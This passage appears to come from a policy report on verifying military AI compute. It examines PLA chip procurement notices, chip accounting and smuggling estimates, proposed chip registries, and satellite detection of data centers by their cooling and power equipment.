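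WireScreen's count covers many more orders for chips. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China to comply with the 2022 rules, and the United States restricted them a year later. A record can cover one chip or several servers, so the number of records doesn't show how many chips were ordered. But if each of the 322 records were an order for one eight-chip server, the total would be about 2,600 chips, bought by many units over several years. Even if all of them were H100s in the same building, in 90 days they could perform less than 2 percent of the computation used to train Grok 4.

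The individual requests also mostly describe work other than training large models. The most informative example in McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* is a PLA laboratory's request in May 2025 for 16 H100s. The laboratory wanted to use a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a smaller Alibaba model in research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling. Sixteen H100s are plenty to run models of that size. They could also complete the fine-tuning run described in the first section in about 11 days, but would need about 31 years to train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens.

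Other buyers had no obvious plan to train a model. In January 2024, a cyber unit asked for four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told The New York Times that the unit might also use them to train an AI system for hacking (*Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*). That is possible, but it is his inference and isn't stated in the notice.

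A much bigger order came from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the PLA. It awarded a contract worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 nodes, or servers, at about $116,000 each. A server with eight H100s would cost about $300,000 installed, so these nodes probably have fewer or slower chips, and some may have no AI chips. At $38,000 per H100, the whole contract sum would buy about 1,450 H100s, which could perform 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, less than 1 percent of Grok 4's training compute.

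But that is still enough to train a strong model. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model, one of the best freely available models when it came out in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The six-operations rule gives roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that run, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. If the university did spend the money on H100s, its cluster could repeat the run in a little over two months. This is more than a small laboratory purchase, although the university has built several of China's best-known supercomputers and may well want the machine for physics simulations.

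### Three reasons to doubt the small numbers

Taken at face value, the notices suggest that the Chinese military buys a few servers at a time, mainly to run or adapt existing models, and has at least one medium-sized cluster. The reliability of this evidence depends on what happens after a notice appears and on which purchases never appear in notices.

The first problem is that the chips in a notice may never be delivered, which would make the notices overstate what the PLA has. WireScreen's records show suppliers agreeing to deliver restricted chips, but The New York Times noted that the records don't document the final delivery. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research institute of the PLA's cyber force, had tenders for American chips fall through after the export controls and had to readvertise them in another form. Someone who counted both the original and the new notices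 would count the same purchases twice.

An award notice is fairly good evidence that a unit got something like what it ordered, and much stronger evidence than a request without an award. Chinese law requires official buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil a tender before naming it the winner, according to a 2024 Reuters report on small Chinese purchases of servers with restricted Nvidia chips. The Wire China found that one supplier, Sitonholy, won a contract in 2022 to supply data-processing accelerators to a PLA cyber unit. The records don't show whether it delivered them, but in 2024 the US Department of Commerce blacklisted the company for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernization.

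The second problem is more serious, because the PLA may never advertise its biggest purchases. It publishes notices largely to attract companies that haven't worked with it before, and Probasco and colleagues think the small budgets and deadlines of three to six months suggest experiments and prototypes. Companies that do well can then be invited to bid for unpublished contracts. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems among more than 9,000 AI-related documents, although the PLA buys warships and missiles, many of which presumably include some automation. If the notices omit those purchases, they could also omit a large training cluster.

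Large contracts can also hide small chip purchases. In late 2022, a PLA signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a $354,000 construction contract that also required four Nvidia workstations, according to The Wire China. C4ADS found the same practice at universities. C4ADS (2026) wrote that its findings almost certainly understated the volume of diverted chips because it counted only chips named in the available documents. CNAS (2025) gives a range centered on about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. That is 2,500 times the C4ADS count for universities and institutes, though the CNAS figure covers a different period and all kinds of buyers.

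The third problem is that the PLA doesn't need to own the computers it trains on. Its logistics force awarded Paratera, a company that sells computing time, a framework contract worth 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) for GPU hours. The chips stay in a civilian data center and the military sends its jobs there. At $2 an hour for an H100, the full contract would pay for 1.4 million chip-hours, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent utilization. That is more than ten times what the 56 chips in the C4ADS count could do in 90 days. In July 2024, a PLA unit also asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, with access to A100s or the older V100s. A core is normally a small part of a processor, but even if each core hour meant an hour on a whole A100, the total would be about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

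If a military unit advertises for rented computing, the rental still appears in procurement notices. If a civilian university trains a model for the PLA on its own machines, the only record of the work might be a research grant. Universities regularly buy restricted chips. WireScreen (2026) found that a single research institution, which appears to be Tsinghua University in Beijing, made 54 purchases of advanced AI hardware in seven months. The machines could be used for ordinary science, military research or both.

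The visible orders are neither a minimum nor a maximum for the PLA's training compute, because some of the advertised chips never arrived and an unknown number of others came through channels that leave no public notice. The notices support the claim that the PLA openly seeks AI chips for many purposes. They also make it unlikely that the PLA has been building a very large training cluster through ordinary public tenders, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it has built one in secret.

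### The argument over Nvidia's chips

The same notices are central to a political dispute over whether the United States should sell advanced chips to China. McFaul and Bresnick argue that American computing strengthens the Chinese military because PLA units order both US-designed chips and Chinese commercial models, such as DeepSeek's, that were trained on such chips. In August 2025, one unit requested a system that would use a DeepSeek model for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison. Another wanted one to help command a group of unmanned vehicles.

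Nvidia rejects this. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. A spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far above the numbers in WireScreen's records. He said China had "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that procurement documents showed the PLA also asking for Huawei chips.

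The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nvidia is right that the visible orders are tiny by the standards of the leading AI companies, and McFaul and Bresnick admit that their documents can't show the scale on which the PLA uses American chips. But a military can benefit from a chip without depending on it. Sixteen H100s could be very useful to a laboratory, even though that number is negligible to Nvidia. Rizzo's comparison with 100,000 chips concerns the largest systems, and fine-tuning an existing model takes far fewer.

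McFaul and Bresnick's argument about commercial models seems stronger than the one about direct purchases. If the PLA can get a capable model from DeepSeek or Alibaba, it has little need to train one from scratch, and we would expect its chip orders to be modest, as they are. DeepSeek's original training run doesn't count as military under the definition used here, but the PLA still benefits from it, and even a perfect count of the PLA's own chips would not reveal that benefit.

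If Nvidia's claim about domestic chips is true, the PLA's compute will be hard to estimate from these datasets. In 2020 CSET found no public orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. By 2026 PLA contractors were advertising their use of Huawei's, and The New York Times cited a forecast that Huawei would make millions of AI chips this year. Most will presumably go to civilian companies, and Nvidia gave no figure for the military's share, but even a few percent of that output would far exceed the orders in all five studies. The C4ADS count excludes Chinese chips by design, so it may leave out the chips that matter most to the PLA's total.

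Both sides also have commercial interests. Nvidia wants permission to sell more chips in China. WireScreen sells access to data like that in its report, and readers have to contact the company to get the full text. WireScreen announced that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips, and Costello told The New York Times that the records showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. Records without proof of delivery don't quite support these claims. WireScreen's counts may still be right, and CSET's own examples make it very likely that the PLA has sought restricted chips many times.

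A verifier should be careful about treating these reports as independent confirmation, because several rely on WireScreen. The New York Times based its article on WireScreen's records, and C4ADS cites WireScreen for three of its four examples. The Wire China, which shares a founder with WireScreen, used the company's database again in a July 2026 article on Nvidia's Chinese partners. It found that the average contract these partners won from blacklisted or military-linked buyers was worth about $250,000, very close to the average in CSET's awards data. CSET's collection is the best check on the other reports. An even better check would be possible if WireScreen published the notices behind its 540 records, with the number of chips in each.

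## Counting chips from the factory to their owners

Procurement notices record only what a military chooses to advertise, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that very few companies can make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins an AI processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that kind of memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If a ministry classifies its contract for 10,000 chips, those chips are still part of the factory's output and the seller's revenue. A verifier can therefore start from the factories' output and try to trace where the chips went without seeing the ministry's records.

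Counting chips this way works less well when the state under suspicion has influence over the chipmaker. By early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A foreign government has little reason to accept Huawei's account of its output. Shipments of foreign memory may offer a partial check, because they limit how many chips Huawei could make in secret while it depends on them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could be around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory.

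### The chip balance and its nuclear counterpart

The count can be written as a balance:

unaccounted-for chips = chips produced − chips traced to known owners − chips retired or destroyed

Nuclear inspectors use a very similar equation for the plutonium or uranium at a facility over a given period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms come from the facility's records, and the last comes from a physical inventory. The remainder is rarely zero, because measurements have errors and material sticks in pipes. Operators report the remainder, and inspectors judge whether it is larger than those errors can explain. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published an account of its plutonium for the previous fifty years. The government had acquired 111.4 tonnes, of which 2.8 tonnes was "inventory difference". The International Atomic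 Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so the difference was equal to about 350 bombs. The department attributed it to causes such as poor measurement and bookkeeping.

Chips should be easier to count because each one is a separate object that can carry a serial number. A complete set of records should therefore balance exactly. Nuclear inspectors already count sealed fuel assemblies as individual items. But no outsider has the full sales ledgers for chips, and nobody has carried out a worldwide physical inventory.

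### The balance at the end of 2025

The best public substitute comes from Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten used in their July 2026 paper.

| | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 | 17% |

Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also gives Google about 5 million, or 25 percent of the world total, and China just over 5 percent, which fits the table. The number of physical chips could be quite different. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, counts as 2.3 H100s. (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers. For most chips the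 16-bit speed would give a similar ratio.)

These totals are already outdated. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips, equal to a tenth of the table's total.

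The 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the last row could fill 33 clusters of 100,000, or 336 clusters of 10,000. Ordinary businesses presumably hold most of them, and the category even includes some owners that Epoch AI can identify with confidence, such as Tesla. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million outside the named companies, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Even this bound would not rule out much, because a million H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent utilization could perform 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the training compute of Grok 4.

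The bound also depends on where a military's chips would be counted, because a secret cluster need not be part of the unexplained million. If the Chinese armed forces have a large secret cluster, many of its chips could be among the 1.12 million that Epoch AI assigns to Chinese customers as a group, without naming them. A treaty partner would learn very little from knowing that those chips were traced to China. If the US military has such a cluster, its chips may well belong to a named cloud company.

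### Errors larger than the cluster

To notice that 100,000 H100-equivalents are missing from a total of 20.2 million, a verifier needs a count accurate to 0.5 percent. To notice that 10,000 are missing, the count has to be accurate to 0.05 percent. Epoch AI's estimates are much less precise. Its *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its 90 percent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Even for a single chip family from a well-studied company, Google's own chips, the interval runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, so 14 clusters of 100,000 could go unnoticed within it.

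The delay between sale and installation adds another error. Epoch AI guesses that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, assuming that installation takes three months. Someone who compared sales with working data centers would therefore count about 4 million as missing, though most would be in crates or unfinished buildings. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, which it reasonably says makes little difference to the total. But an error of even 1 percent would be 202,000 H100-equivalents, twice the size of the larger of the two clusters.

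In nuclear accounting, the remainder is the difference between two independent figures, the books and the physical inventory. Epoch AI has only one overall count of chips, which it builds mostly from chipmakers' revenue. It divides Nvidia's sales among the biggest buyers using company statements, capital spending and analysts' estimates, and assigns the rest to "Other". A secret purchase by a ministry would make "Other" slightly bigger without creating a discrepancy for someone to investigate.

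The division also involves judgment. To reconcile analysts' figures for 2025, Epoch AI raised Amazon's share of Nvidia's data center revenue by one percentage point and lowered Google's by one. Nvidia made more than half of the world's AI computing power, so one percentage point of everything it has sold is at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. These adjustments are sensible for studying the AI industry, but each is about as big as the cluster a treaty partner would be looking for.

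A second count, taken at the owners' data centers, could be checked against the estimate. Epoch AI did something similar for xAI, estimating the company's holdings from the working capacity of its sites. The customs data in *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, nearly twice the share in the ownership data. This difference suggests how much the answer for a single country can change with the method. It isn't proof of hidden chips, because the two figures measure different things over different periods.

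### When the owner isn't the user

Even a perfect list of owners wouldn't show who uses the chips. When a customer rents computing from a cloud company, Epoch AI assigns the chips to the cloud company. The chips in Amazon's classified clouds for US intelligence agencies would presumably count as Amazon's, along with the chips that serve online shops.

A list of chip owners can miss even a very large user if it rents its chips. OpenAI rents nearly all of its chips, and at the end of 2025 it was probably the largest user of AI computing among the leading developers. Epoch AI found this only by making a separate estimate of use, which covers just five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI. Together they used about 6.1 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. The remaining 10 million or so run advertising systems, cloud services and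 much else. A cluster of 100,000 reserved for a defense ministry would be about 1 percent of that remainder. Epoch AI is not confident even about how Google divides its own chips, and its estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

Rental contracts can also form chains. Microsoft rents computing from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out to its own customers, and SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. The same chips could serve a commercial laboratory this year and a military customer next year without changing owners. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that many of the machines are available remotely, so their location doesn't show who is using them. Epoch AI's figure for China leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, so a Chinese military contractor could train a model on chips that are counted in the balance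 as Malaysian or American.

Cloud companies know who is paying them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates monitoring through providers' existing billing records as usable now. But each provider sees only its own customers, and billing records don't cover machines that a state runs for itself. A verifier would need the list of chip owners to find the cloud companies, and then those companies' records to find the military customers.

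### Chips smuggled to China

Other chips leave the balance when a buyer in, say, Singapore acquires them legally and they end up in China despite US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two kinds of evidence. One is diversion evidence, which comes from indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90 percent of that. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

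The Megaspeed case is a chip balance for a single company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could find the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The remaining 50,000 are mostly recent models, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has shown that they went to China, and Epoch AI's range for this case starts at zero. The company is hard to investigate because, as C4ADS reports, it has a complicated web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

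To estimate total smuggling from known cases, Epoch AI has to guess what fraction of smuggling is detected. Its central guess is 25 percent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60. This guess affects the smuggling estimate more than any other input. If all the allegations were true, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply about 350,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10 percent would imply 2.8 million.

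Resale evidence comes from the market inside China, where journalists have interviewed dealers and seen contracts and photographs of the chips. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then increased the result to account for buyers who import chips without a dealer.

Because many of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input from its plausible range and calculates a total. The totals form a distribution. The median total was about 530,000 H100-equivalents for diversion and 700,000 for resale. Epoch AI then averaged the draws, giving more weight to diversion because indictments often contain specific quantities.

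Averaging made the combined range narrower than either original range, which is justified only if the errors in the two sets of evidence are largely independent. They probably aren't, because several cases appear in both sets and both depend heavily on press investigations. The true uncertainty is likely somewhat greater than the published interval.

| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% interval (H100-equivalents) |
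|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 only | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 only | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk, through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

ChinaTalk's estimate built on the one from CNAS, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its resale calculation, so the estimates revise a shared approach more than they independently confirm one another. Epoch AI's total for the two years is 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47 percent higher in H100-equivalents. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's powerful Blackwell generation.

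Trade statistics provide some separate support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, well within Epoch AI's estimate for all routes.

Smuggling changes who has the chips but not the world total, because somebody bought them legally first. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave smuggled chips out of China's share, so most of them are probably in "Other". Moving 660,000 chips from "Other" to China raises China's total from 1.12 million to 1.78 million and lowers "Other" to 2.7 million. At the top of the range of smuggling estimates, China would have 2.7 million chips, more than half of them smuggled.

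Neither stream of evidence shows who used the chips. Most presumably went to companies, though the Chinese military has sought restricted chips in its tenders. If 2 percent of the central estimate went to the armed forces, they would have received about 13,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the smaller of the two clusters.

### Registries and what they would miss

Export controls don't fix this on their own because, as Ansari observes, they depend on knowing who is using a chip after its sale but provide no way to find out. The usual proposal is a registry that records each chip when it leaves the factory and every time it changes hands. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes an early and influential version that combines checks on training runs with monitoring of the chip supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips.

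Seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations, and six include tracking chip production. Only two include financial intelligence, which suggests that people who design such agreements don't expect to rely much on spending records. Koopmanschap and Barten's own proposal would track each new AI chip through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored facility. Transfers outside the system would be refused by default, and any factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production.

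A registry would make the count far more precise than revenue estimates that are uncertain by a factor of two, because inspectors could check the registry by sampling. Suppose a company has 5 million registered chips and has secretly moved 100,000 of them, or 2 percent, somewhere else. If inspectors ask to see 150 chips chosen at random by serial number, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95 percent. Detecting a loss of 10,000 chips with the same confidence takes about 1,500 checks. This works only if the company can't predict the sample or bring chips back in time for the inspection.

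The physical checks are essential because smugglers can produce convincing paperwork. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation, but Epoch AI counts its 2,400 chips as diverted. Malaysia has required permits to export or transship advanced US chips since 2025. In Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026), customs officials describe finding 30 AI servers, declared as electric components, at the country's main airport. They linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers.

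Chips with built-in reporting mechanisms would reduce the need for visits. Ansari cites an estimate that these mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, which means the early 2030s at best. Ansari also argues that it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, even if the hardware isn't tamper-proof. The IAEA uses this standard for nuclear verification.

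A registry of owners would identify users only if cloud companies also had to record which customers had reserved which chips. Governments may refuse to list the locations of chips in secret facilities, but they might agree to let manufacturers and cloud companies report one total for all classified customers. This would turn part of the unexplained remainder into a declared number.

Chips sold before the registry began would be harder to track, because their owners would have to declare them and a state could leave out a hidden cluster. If a registry had started at the end of 2025 and the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the older chips would make up only about 16 percent of the total after two years. But they would still amount to some 20 million H100-equivalents, minus those that had failed. They might also become more useful with age, because better algorithms reduce the compute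 needed to reach a given capability. An unregistered cluster of 100,000 H100s could still train a model on the scale of the leading commercial ones.

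## Finding the buildings that hold the chips

Chips missing from every registry still need a building, electricity and a way to get rid of heat. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 145 megawatts for its computing equipment alone, enough for nearly three cities the size of Albany, New York. Looking for the building is a useful check on the chip balance because it doesn't depend on sales records. It works well for the largest sites but badly for small ones, and it reveals very little about what the chips are doing.

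### What a large cluster shows from outside

Cooling equipment is the most useful sign that a building holds AI chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary server rack. Air can't carry away that much heat, so liquid takes it out of the racks and large machines release it outdoors. Cooling towers, which evaporate water, have a few big fans, while air-cooled chillers, which blow air over coils of refrigerant, have many small ones.

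Epoch AI also looks for rows of backup generators and for a substation, where power from the grid arrives. It looks for all three because a factory or warehouse may have one of them. But Amazon's standard data center, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, has no obvious fans outside. Meta houses part of its Prometheus site in Ohio in weatherproof tents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

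Construction is easier to see than operation. Free ten-meter images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story or another database, and sometimes finds one while looking for another. Its researchers then study satellite images, permits and company statements, and estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment:

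IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources such as lighting and power supplies. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. It estimates each cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products.

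At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and its model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts. Epoch AI has been able to check only one other estimate against a known cooling capacity, and that one was also nearly perfect. Against less direct references, such as chip counts, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value.

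These are good results, but Epoch AI tuned the model with the same reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

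The next step converts power into chips:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The first overhead covers the other parts of the server, and the second, about 1.14, covers the rest of the computing equipment. A standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Multiplying by 1.14 gives 1.45 kilowatts per chip, which matches the earlier figure of about 690 H100s per megawatt. The equivalent figure for GB200s is 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt. For a commercial site, Epoch AI can usually infer the chip type from the owner and the opening date. A verifier who found a 100-megawatt building on a military base would have much less evidence of the chip type, and might only be able to narrow the estimate to between 69,000 and 121,000 H100-equivalents.

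The range would be wider in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia had 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, or only about 480 per megawatt. A state that relies on chips with so little computing power per megawatt needs a bigger, more conspicuous site for the same amount of computing.

The Horinger estimate also shows how researchers judge whether a building is in use. Moving fans leave colored traces in satellite images, and Epoch AI took these as a sign that three of the buildings were operating. In March 2026, water vapor was visible above one building's cooling towers but not above those of another building, which still had a crane over it. One of the site's three zones doesn't appear to have enough cooling for AI. But Epoch AI also used company disclosures and local government announcements, which might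 not exist for a military site.

### How much of the world's computing researchers have located

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites when the database opened in November 2025. These sites held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 percent of the world's AI computing. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten applied the same percentage to a world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, but 2.5 million is only 12 percent of that total.

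The 15 percent figure was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 44 percent coverage across 86 sites in September 2026. By December 3, Epoch AI's estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The 15 percent therefore mainly reflected how many sites a small team had studied by then. Coverage may grow more slowly from here, because much of the remaining computing could be in sites below 100 megawatts, which attract less attention.

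Epoch AI's database shows that outsiders can measure a large site once they know where it is. But its rapid progress with commercial sites doesn't mean that Epoch AI could find a secret one, since many of its leads come from companies that want people to know what they are building.

### Comparing announcements with images

Companies also exaggerate, and satellite images can help show whether a claim is true. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* checks a developer's claim about a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced the 100-megawatt project on October 15, 2024, and said construction had begun. An image from the day before showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site, which supports Khazna's claim that construction had begun.

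On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 showed that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the metal frame did not appear nearly complete until August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had originally promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. A verifier who relied on the original date would have expected computing to start more than a year too early.

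The second case is xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, where the local utility had published the capacity of one large substation, 150 megawatts. Later images showed a third substation of about the same size, so it probably had about the same capacity, which the utility later confirmed. Epoch AI's estimate from the cooling equipment was much less precise, at 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

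Aerial photographs of the Memphis site in April 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permits for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After complaints, the company removed the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The images exposed the breach only because the permits were public and residents could compare the number of turbines with the number allowed.

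### How detection weakens as sites get smaller

A military cluster could be far smaller than Colossus. Koopmanschap and Barten asked how easily outsiders could find sites of different sizes if nobody tried to hide them. They assumed that 1,000 H100-equivalents draw roughly one megawatt. The last column assumes 40 percent utilization for 90 days, as in the earlier examples.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power | Detection from outside | Training compute in 90 days (FLOP) |
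|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly possible | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Much harder | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | No distinctive exterior | 3.1 × 10²³ |

The data center counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. They are probably too low because the study had little data on China and on companies' private data centers.

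Cooling towers of this kind make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, and few buildings that small have a large set of towers beside them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only 3 percent of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. But the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so that is still well over 100,000 with towers. Most of these presumably have a small unit on the roof, and the search depends on telling them apart from buildings with larger arrays.

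A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and a cluster of 100 would fit in a shipping container. Clusters this small still matter because a thousand H100s could do about as much computation in 90 days as DeepSeek needed to train V3, and a hundred are enough for the fine-tuning run in the first section.

Electricity records have similar limits. A data center's demand stays fairly flat day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, chip factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock. The US government has identified 137 such mines, some of which draw hundreds of megawatts. A verifier who finds a steady 10-megawatt load therefore has reason to look more closely at the building. If the utility cooperates, combining its records with satellite images would shorten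 the list of candidates.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from a test of a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centers from satellite images. The classifier recognized every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller sites, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate. Even a classifier that detected a third of small data centers would miss all four about 20 percent of the time. The four missed sites were the only ones below 10 megawatts, and none was between 3.2 and 10, so the real limit could be well below 10. Recognizing a data center in a chosen image is also easier than finding one in a whole country, where even a low rate of false alarms would produce thousands of buildings to check.

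Imagery specialists disagree about how well such a search would work. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite images a good first filter for sites of 10 megawatts or more. The Federation of American Scientists, whose study deals mainly with sites above 50 megawatts, considers the images poorly suited to finding even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look generic. Heim and Pilz argued in 2024 that the number, type and power use of chips are hard to determine from images. The federation's caution seems justified for now, because no public study has searched a large area and reported how many known data centers it missed.

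Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about. Their results also assume that no one is hiding the site. They conclude that if someone is, outsiders can't rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They also leave out legal and political obstacles, which could stop a search before the technical limits do.

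The limit is also a limit on power, because satellites can identify these buildings only by their cooling equipment. Each new generation of chips therefore lets a state do more training with the same power, in a building that is equally hard to find.

### What changes on military land

On a military base, outsiders can still see cooling equipment and substations, but they may not have the documents that explain them. A US city can't require the Army to get a local building permit, though air-quality rules usually still apply to the generators. A base may also buy all its electricity through one account, so the utility's records would combine a computing hall's use with that of housing and workshops. Without these documents, a verifier can't easily repeat the method used in Memphis, where public figures for one substation helped estimate the capacity of another.

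It is also harder to tell what a computing building is for. Intelligence agencies use big computers to break codes and process satellite images, and nuclear weapons laboratories use them for simulations. El Capitan, a supercomputer the US government built mainly for nuclear weapons work, draws about 30 megawatts and has more than 40,000 AMD accelerators that can also train AI models. Its cooling equipment would look the same from above whichever job it was doing.

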